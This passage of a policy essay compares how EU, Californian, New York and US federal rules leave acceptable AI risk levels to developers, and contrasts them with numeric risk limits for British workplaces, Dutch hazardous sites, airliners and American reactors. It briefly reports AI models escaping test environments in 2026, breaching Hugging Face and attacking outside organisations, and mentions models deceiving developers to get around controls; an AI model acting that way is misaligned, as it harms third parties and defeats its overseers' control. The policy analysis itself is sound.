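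### The AI Office's powers and its first cases

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

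The Commission's first known cases involve AI models that escaped from test environments in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

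The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research. Lawyers were already questioning whether the Act covered the incidents when the requests became public (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Signatories to the code are also expected to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

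These cases will probably depend on how the companies contained and tested their models. They may not settle whether a regulator can overrule a company's choice of acceptable risk.

### Could the AI Office reject a threshold as too lax?

The AI Office could probably challenge Developer A's threshold, but it could more easily attack the reasoning than the level itself. It could cite the code's requirement that a developer justify how its criteria ensure that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The code also requires an appropriate safety margin and a framework that is at least state of the art. If every other leading developer required filters to stop 99% of dangerous attempts, the AI Office could argue that Developer A's 80% was below the state of the art.

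The Act itself requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, and following the code does not prove that they have done so. The AI Office could therefore evaluate Developer A's model, conclude that a 1 in 500 annual chance of mass casualties was a serious concern, and request stronger safeguards without having to show that the company had broken its own framework.

Developer A would reply that neither text contains a limit of 1 in 500 or any other numeric limit, and that the AI Office had no legal authority to replace the company's risk tolerance with its own. It could add that EU law requires measures to be proportionate. If the dispute led to a fine, the EU's Court of Justice could review it, and the judges would have to decide how much risk was too much with very little text to guide them. The AI Office would have a strong case if the threshold were extreme, but a much weaker one if it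 were merely higher than the Office would like.

The present rules also discourage developers from being precise about risk. Because Developer A stated a probability, the AI Office had a specific figure to object to. A company that wrote "unlikely" would be harder to challenge, even if its model carried the same risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no maximum probability for severe harm, and the code does not require one.

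The EU could still set the missing risk level in other ways. The AI Office could publish the kind of guidance that the December draft anticipated, since signatories agreed to interpret the code in accordance with the office's guidance on the Act. But the guidance it planned to issue alongside the final code was about the scope of the rules, such as when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on its own duties. The office can also encourage updates to the code, but according to the third draft, a new version would need the signatories' agreement.

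A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than the code, which the drafters expected to be used only until a standard was ready. So far neither a standard nor Commission guidance appears to define an acceptable level of systemic risk.

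## What do American law and international pledges leave to developers?

American statutes leave the level of acceptable risk to developers even more plainly than European law does. California requires the largest companies to publish their thresholds and follow them, and New York has largely copied this approach. The federal government has gone further in practice by forcing models off the market, but it has not published the standard it used.

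### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An earlier draft set the number of people at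 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The definition is precise about severity but not likelihood, since "material" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. It determines which risks a company must write about, but doesn't prohibit anything.

California lets a developer leave out the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public source is something other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot exclude a risk just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. For dangerous information, this sets the baseline for marginal risk at a world without these models and keeps it from drifting as each company compares itself with the last release.

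A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The company only has to describe its approach to those standards, so the requirement is much weaker than a state-of-the-art clause.

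The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to comply with its own framework, but not when it merely chooses a lax threshold.

The two developers from the European example show what this means. Developer A requires its filters to stop 80% of dangerous attempts. Developer B also has a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, and has restricted its model so that only two would-be attackers a year can use it. Now suppose a new jailbreak reduces Developer B's filters to 70%, while Developer A's still stop 80%:

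- Developer A: the risk is still 1 in 500 per year, and it is complying with its framework.
- Developer B: 2 × 0.3 × 1/5,000 ≈ 1 in 8,300 per year, and it is in breach.

California could fine Developer B if it carried on, even though its model is about 17 times safer. Developer B could avoid this by loosening its limit, since the law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company's lawyers would presumably notice this before the framework was written and advise against including the number.

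The law does discourage some bad behaviour. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger. A company that privately believed its model was dangerous would therefore find it hard to keep denying it.

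Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes from a test environment and hacks another company without hurting anyone, the developer generally has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the escapes in the summer of 2026 may not have met that condition.

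Supporters see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and lets public bodies check their claims. The report's contributors had close ties to the institutions concerned. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser OpenAI.

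Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a strong case for learning first, given how quickly the technology changes. But an official can verify that Developer A's filters stop 80% of attempts without asking whether 80% is enough. The researchers write that SB 53 should not be the final step, and that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed company frameworks must be. If the state required frameworks to give the likelihood of harm as well as its severity, it would at least learn what level of risk companies are accepting.

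Legislators had considered stronger checks in the draft with the 100-person figure. It would have brought in outside auditors, starting in 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow. The auditors would have examined whether companies followed their own safety protocols, but companies would still have decided what to put in them.

### New York removes a ban on "unreasonable risk"

New York's legislature came closer to imposing a limit that developers don't set themselves. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

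This was an outside limit without a number, so a court would have had to decide what was reasonable, as in the case of the tugs without radios. A prosecutor could have argued that Developer A's 1 in 500 chance of mass casualties was unreasonable even if its framework allowed it. Developer A would have pointed to the model's benefits, and perhaps to competitors that did no better. The result would have been hard to predict.

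Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The new version drops the ban and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), "closely tracks" California's law.

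| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is too much? | A court, case by case | The developer | The developer |
| Is there a ban on risky releases? | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is "unreasonable" | No | No |
| Fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
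| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The fine amounts come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which adds that Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. Neither amount would do much by itself to deter companies with revenue above $500 million.

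Hochul's complaint that the standard wasn't specific enough was fair. A developer reading "unreasonable risk" could not tell whether it had to keep the chance of a massacre below 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Legislators could have made the standard more specific or asked a regulator to do so. Instead, they removed it and left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

New York's amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, and large developers will pay assessments towards the cost of oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department could probably use its rules to demand clearer frameworks, but it would have more trouble imposing a risk level because, under the statute, developers choose their own.

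Illinois adopted a similar framework in 2026, also inspired by SB 53. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the White House has proposed to pre-empt state AI laws without creating any new regulatory body. If Congress passed that proposal without adding duties of its own, developers would no longer be legally required even to keep their own commitments.

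### Federal review by an unpublished standard

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). The order also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

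This was formally voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the order and these interventions together amount to licensing in practice.

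That description fits the June withdrawal well. An outside body overruled a developer's decision to release a model, and did so faster than the EU's AI Office probably could. But the withdrawal is a much less useful example of threshold-setting. Applicants for a reactor or aircraft licence can read the criteria beforehand, whereas here a company could find out how much risk would lead to a withdrawal, or what it would have to change to get its model back, only by asking the officials concerned.

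The administration had still not released its framework by autumn. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump that the review process "must be public" and that the government should develop it transparently (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to share information about it.

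There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. Published test questions could end up in training data, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the threshold itself. The government could announce, without revealing any tests, that it will block a model that raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than 1 in 10,000 per year. Secrecy also makes it hard to show that officials treat companies equally, which is especially concerning when the government is publicly at odds with one of them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Anthropic's chief executive as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters.

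### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

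1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
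4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord's design is sensible for a company that already knows what its controls should achieve, but the accord doesn't specify what that is. Developer A could meet all four points by having an internal team, an auditor and a board committee each confirm, correctly, that its filters stop 80% of dangerous attempts. The sentence about hacking comes closest to a common limit, because it identifies a result that companies should prevent. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models did roughly that.

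The accord creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

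Participants read that last clause differently. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The regular meetings could matter most, since they might produce the shared definition of good practice that a later state-of-the-art clause would need. But if six companies wrote that definition in private, it would also raise the problem of regulated firms setting their own standard.

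### Amodei's five principles

Two months later, Amodei set out five elements for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

- Companies would carry out a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks.
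- Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can work on its successors.
- Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

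The second principle would take control of the threshold away from developers. The government could block commercial releases as well as internal training or deployment if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes how critics see the current federal system.

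"Unacceptable" would still need a definition, since it is about as specific as the "unreasonable" that New York deleted, and a careful process does not determine how large a risk the agency should tolerate. The agency would improve on New York's ban in timing and expertise, because it would have test results and decide before release, whereas a court would probably decide after a disaster or a prosecution.

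Anthropic has an interest in rules that apply to every developer, since they would bind its competitors to precautions it has already adopted or says it wants. Amodei argues openly that even if most companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, and that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier statement that it could not follow its strictest recommendations alone. Anthropic has also asked government to choose a figure for acceptable risk but has not proposed one itself, although it is the company best placed to do so.

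The speed limit also has a definitional problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether self-improvement would include using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Without an enforceable definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. Although Lorica is generally wary of new AI regulation and considers the odds of catastrophe fairly low, he thinks companies shouldn't write their own rules. He would like independent testers to resemble Underwriters Laboratories, the long-established product-testing organisation, more than the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the banks whose securities they rated.

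Prospects for AI regulation in Congress are uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation and that a majority large enough to override the veto was unlikely.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. Its two principles are "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold (OpenAI). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would tie the earliest of these limits to people's ability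 to keep monitoring a model's behaviour.

The measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, the text-prediction score that Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward a week earlier. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

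If a model assigns probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 to the two pieces of a text, its perplexity is the square root of 4 × 16, or 8. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. A shared limit might forbid developers to let a model's perplexity on an agreed text fall below, say, 7 until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

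In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Tenobrus, a commentator at the evaluation group METR, points out that perplexity, unlike a compute threshold, captures gains from more efficient training, but doubts that it is exactly the right metric for pacing development. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one metric among several. OpenAI also published its internal scores, which let competitors see where it stood.

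Perplexity is much weaker as a threshold for danger. The scores describe a base model, before the later training that turns it into a capable agent. In the novice case, a developer could remove most material about pathogens from the training data, which would greatly reduce the help the model could give but change its overall perplexity very little. Scores are also comparable only when everyone uses the same text and somebody keeps that text out of the training data. A perplexity threshold would be a numeric limit on capability, which is easy to mistake for a numeric limit on risk.

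OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. It says society must decide how far superintelligence should surpass human intelligence. The writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because requiring proof of safeguards at each step would be a substantial change if anyone other than the developer judged the proof. But until someone specifies these details, every company can support the proposal without changing its plans.

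### The Paris Call and the United Nations

International pledges have been no more specific. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. *The Next Web* reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The Seoul commitments had at least asked each company to define an intolerable risk for itself.

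The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A common limit among the signatories would not have covered several of the strongest developers, who account for much of the risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to *Al Jazeera*. Governments that answer his call will have to decide whether the framework should set an acceptable level of risk. Neither the Paris signatories nor any American legislature has yet agreed on one.

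## How do regulated industries put a number on acceptable risk?

Regulators in several older industries have published figures for how much risk of death is too much, which the Paris signatories and the American legislatures did not do. The best-known figures cover British workplaces, airliners, American nuclear reactors and Dutch chemical sites. Most are less binding than they look, because regulators treat them as guidelines and rely heavily on other rules. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI developers still make comparatively little use of such established risk management.

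### Britain's limits and the duty between them

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year as unacceptable for any substantial group of workers, with rare exceptions. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year for risks that people have to bear for the benefit of society as a whole. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable for both groups.

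These figures grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with a document that quotes him as writing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the 2001 framework developed from that document.

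HSE based the two upper limits on international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control. It justified the lower figure by comparing it with the everyday risk of death. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra risk of 1 in a million increases it by only one part in 10,000.

Between the upper and lower figures, an employer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The legal meaning of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

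An invented factory shows the effect of the word "grossly". Suppose 200 people work there, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, and new equipment would halve that risk for 20 years. The equipment would prevent

200 × 1/20,000 × 1/2 × 20 = 0.1 deaths.

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so safety equipment expected to prevent 0.1 deaths has a benefit of £100,000. If the equipment costs £150,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the employer would probably have to buy it under the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If it costs £5 million, fifty times the benefit, the employer could reasonably refuse. Neither the court nor HSE fixed the exact ratio of cost to benefit at which an employer may refuse.

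HSE designed this framework to combine a limit on individual risk, a comparison of costs and benefits, and the use of good technology, because it thought each would fail alone. For instance, a rule based only on the "state of the art" would require furniture makers to install the technology that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. If the rule only compared costs and benefits, there would be no upper limit on the risk to any one person.

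The upper limits have little direct effect. HSE writes that they "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the annual death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. HSE calls its figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense. The law instead requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

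Public concern can also lead to regulation when the measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. Public consultation supported the licences, and HSE took this as a sign that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people.

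### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people could die at once. If 10,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in a million chance per year of dying in an accident there, accidents could kill one person about once a century, or all 10,000 people together about once in a million years.

Regulators distinguish these cases with an F-N curve, which plots how often accidents that kill *N* or more people occur, or are allowed to occur. An accident that kills 100 people therefore also counts towards the frequency of accidents that kill at least 10.

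Suppose a site has two possible accidents. A fire would kill 10 people and has a probability of 8 in a million per year. A toxic release would kill 100 people and has a probability of 0.3 in a million per year. Two points on the site's curve are:

- For 10 or more deaths, both accidents count: 8 + 0.3 = 8.3 in a million per year.
- For 100 or more deaths, only the toxic release counts: 0.3 in a million per year.

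Whether the site is acceptable depends on the line that a regulator draws on the same graph. The Dutch government's guide value is

F(N) = 1 / (1,000 × N²) per year,

for accidents that kill at least 10 people. This allows 10 in a million per year for 10 or more deaths, and 0.1 in a million for 100 or more. The example site passes at the first point but exceeds the guide value threefold at the second.

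Because the formula squares the number of deaths, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer, which makes the Dutch line unusually strict about large disasters. In the example, the fire accounts for more expected deaths per year than the toxic release (80 versus 30 in a million), yet only the toxic release exceeds the guide value. The Dutch line reflects a deliberate value judgement that a hundred deaths in one accident are worse than a hundred separate deaths.

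In one comparable published criterion, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a community on the Thames beside large industrial installations. After reports on the danger went to Parliament and the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion, but it cautions that the figure may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and the same caution would apply to AI.

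At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives 1 in 2.5 million per year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. This is partly because the two figures have different purposes. The British criterion is the highest risk an existing site may impose, and the operator must still reduce the risk below it where practicable. The Dutch use their guide value mainly when planning new sites or new homes near old ones. Even so, the two countries are neighbours with similar industries, and their figures for the same kind of accident differ so much that neither can simply be a measure of what modern societies will accept.

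### A binding limit in the Netherlands

The Dutch limit on individual risk from a hazardous site is 1 in a million per year. This is the chance that an accident there would kill someone who stayed at one spot nearby all year without protection. The government started from the age group with the lowest death rate, children of about 10 to 14, whose annual chance of dying was roughly 1 in 10,000. It decided that a hazardous site should add no more than 1% to that.

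In 2000 an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede killed 23 people. A 2004 government decree then made the individual limit binding for homes, schools and hospitals near hazardous sites. The F-N line remained a guide value, so a local authority could approve a plan that exceeded it but had to give its reasons publicly.

The binding limit works partly because land-use planning offers a fairly cheap way to comply. If the calculated risk at a proposed housing estate is too high, the authority can move the estate. HSE makes the same point about its own planning advice, which is much stricter than its limits for existing risks. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with rebuilding a plant. HSE advises against most significant housing developments where the risk to a typical resident would exceed 10 in a million per year, and it raises no safety objection below 1 in a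 million.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour looks the strictest. It applies to the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition, usually one that would cause multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

The derivation is surprisingly rough. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. The European guidance in *AMJ 25.1309* gives the same starting point and attributes it to historical evidence. The British officials then estimated that a tenth of these accidents resulted from the aircraft's systems:

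1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

This was the allowance for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

The number therefore combines a historical accident rate with a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. If a modern aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be three times the original allowance. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under it and its accompanying engineering rules have had an acceptable safety record, which supports the number better than its derivation does.

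The limit is strict for a single failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate 90 million flight hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in that time.

Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. A "hazardous" failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, may occur up to about once in 10 million hours, and a "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins, up to about once in 100,000 hours. The severity rating therefore determines which limit the manufacturer has to meet, and rating a failure one level less severe relaxes that limit a hundredfold.

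The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance offers one in a billion as a way to interpret those words, but the number does not bind manufacturers by itself. The FAA accepts a calculated value up to three times higher as being of the right order. Meeting the number is still not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also states that the figures are not its goals for the accident rate.

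### Goals for American reactors

American nuclear law requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. For the first two decades of nuclear power, regulators judged designs by conservative engineering assumptions because nobody could estimate a reactor's overall risk. The first method for doing so appeared in 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an advisory committee recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consider numeric goals, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

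In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined acceptable risk from nuclear plants relative to other dangers. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, converts these into annual limits of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

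A plant's operator cannot calculate such risks without making assumptions about the weather and how fast people evacuate. Regulators therefore also wanted a figure that depends mainly on the plant. The NRC's tentative 1983 policy limited the probability of a large-scale core melt to 1 in 10,000 per year. The commissioners left this limit out of the final policy but brought back a similar figure in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". Like a capability threshold, the benchmark covers an event that comes before the harm and is easier to assess. A fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the benchmark, would have a core-damage accident about once a century.

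Another intermediate figure failed. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it did not define "large". NRC staff spent years trying to define it and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. The NRC let them stop. A round number that looks reasonable as a proxy can imply a very different level of risk from the one intended.

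The safety goals are not licensing requirements. NRC staff have said the policy statement "was not a regulation", though it influenced how the agency regulates. In 1990 the commissioners explained that estimates of reactor risk were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. They also declined to require new designs to meet a core-damage figure of 1 in 100,000 per year, even though the industry had proposed it for itself. The NRC has not changed the policy statement since 1986.

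The goals also cover only deaths, not contaminated land or the loss of a town, which are a major part of what people fear from a nuclear accident. A plant could therefore meet both health goals and still make a large area uninhabitable, provided everyone left in time. NRC staff pointed out this omission in 1997, citing Chernobyl. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency considered adding economic losses to its policy but decided to update its cost-benefit guidance instead.

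| | Main figures | Where they came from | Who set them | Do they bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces and industrial sites | 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker; 1 in 10,000 for the public; 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 or more | International agreements; ministers' judgement about Canvey Island | HSE, after a public inquiry and debate in Parliament | No, but the ALARP duty does |
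| Airliners | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | The accident rate in the 1960s | British aviation authority, then the FAA and European regulators | The figure is guidance; the words "extremely improbable" bind |
| American reactors | 0.1% of existing risks; 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage | Comparison with other causes of death | NRC | No, they are goals |
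| Dutch hazardous sites | 1 in a million per year for an individual; 1/(1,000 × N²) for N or more deaths | 1% of the lowest death rate of any age group | Dutch government | The individual limit does; the F-N line is a guide |

### Do past risks show what people accept?

Nearly all these figures are based on risks that people already lived with. The American engineer Chauncey Starr set out the theory behind this approach in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 article in *Science*. He argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, so historical death rates reveal its preferences.

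Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as driving, flying, hunting and skiing with their estimated benefit in money. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

Psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues challenged Starr's view in 1978, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They asked 76 people (members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses) to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered most of the existing risks too high, whereas Starr's view implied that they would be fairly content with them. They wanted stricter standards not only for involuntary risks but also for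 those that were unfamiliar, hard to control or potentially catastrophic.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the study can't establish how much risk Americans in general would accept. The study's logical criticism of Starr is much stronger. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it or have no say. A method that treats existing risks as acceptable therefore turns past failures of regulation into future standards. The method is also of little use for a new technology, which has no history from which to infer people's preferences.

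Defenders of Starr's approach can reply that surveys have problems too. Participants don't have to give up anything for the safety they ask for, whereas behaviour at least reflects real trade-offs. Survey answers can also change with the wording of a question.

The regulators' figures support both sides. HSE is stricter about risks imposed on the public than about those workers face, as Starr would predict, but by a factor of 10 rather than 1,000. Canvey Island supports the critics, because ministers were deciding about existing installations that would have been expensive to remove, and HSE applies much tighter figures when the alternative is simply to build houses elsewhere. Fischhoff and his colleagues later argued that people do not accept risks in isolation but choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits. HSE's practice fits that description better than it fits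 the idea of a single level of risk that society tolerates.

### What the numbers do in practice

In all four systems, a public authority chooses the figure, but the company seeking approval usually does the calculation. An aircraft manufacturer classifies its own failure conditions and estimates their probabilities. A reactor operator commissions the risk model of its own plant. The regulator reviews the work and can reject it, but seldom redoes it from scratch.

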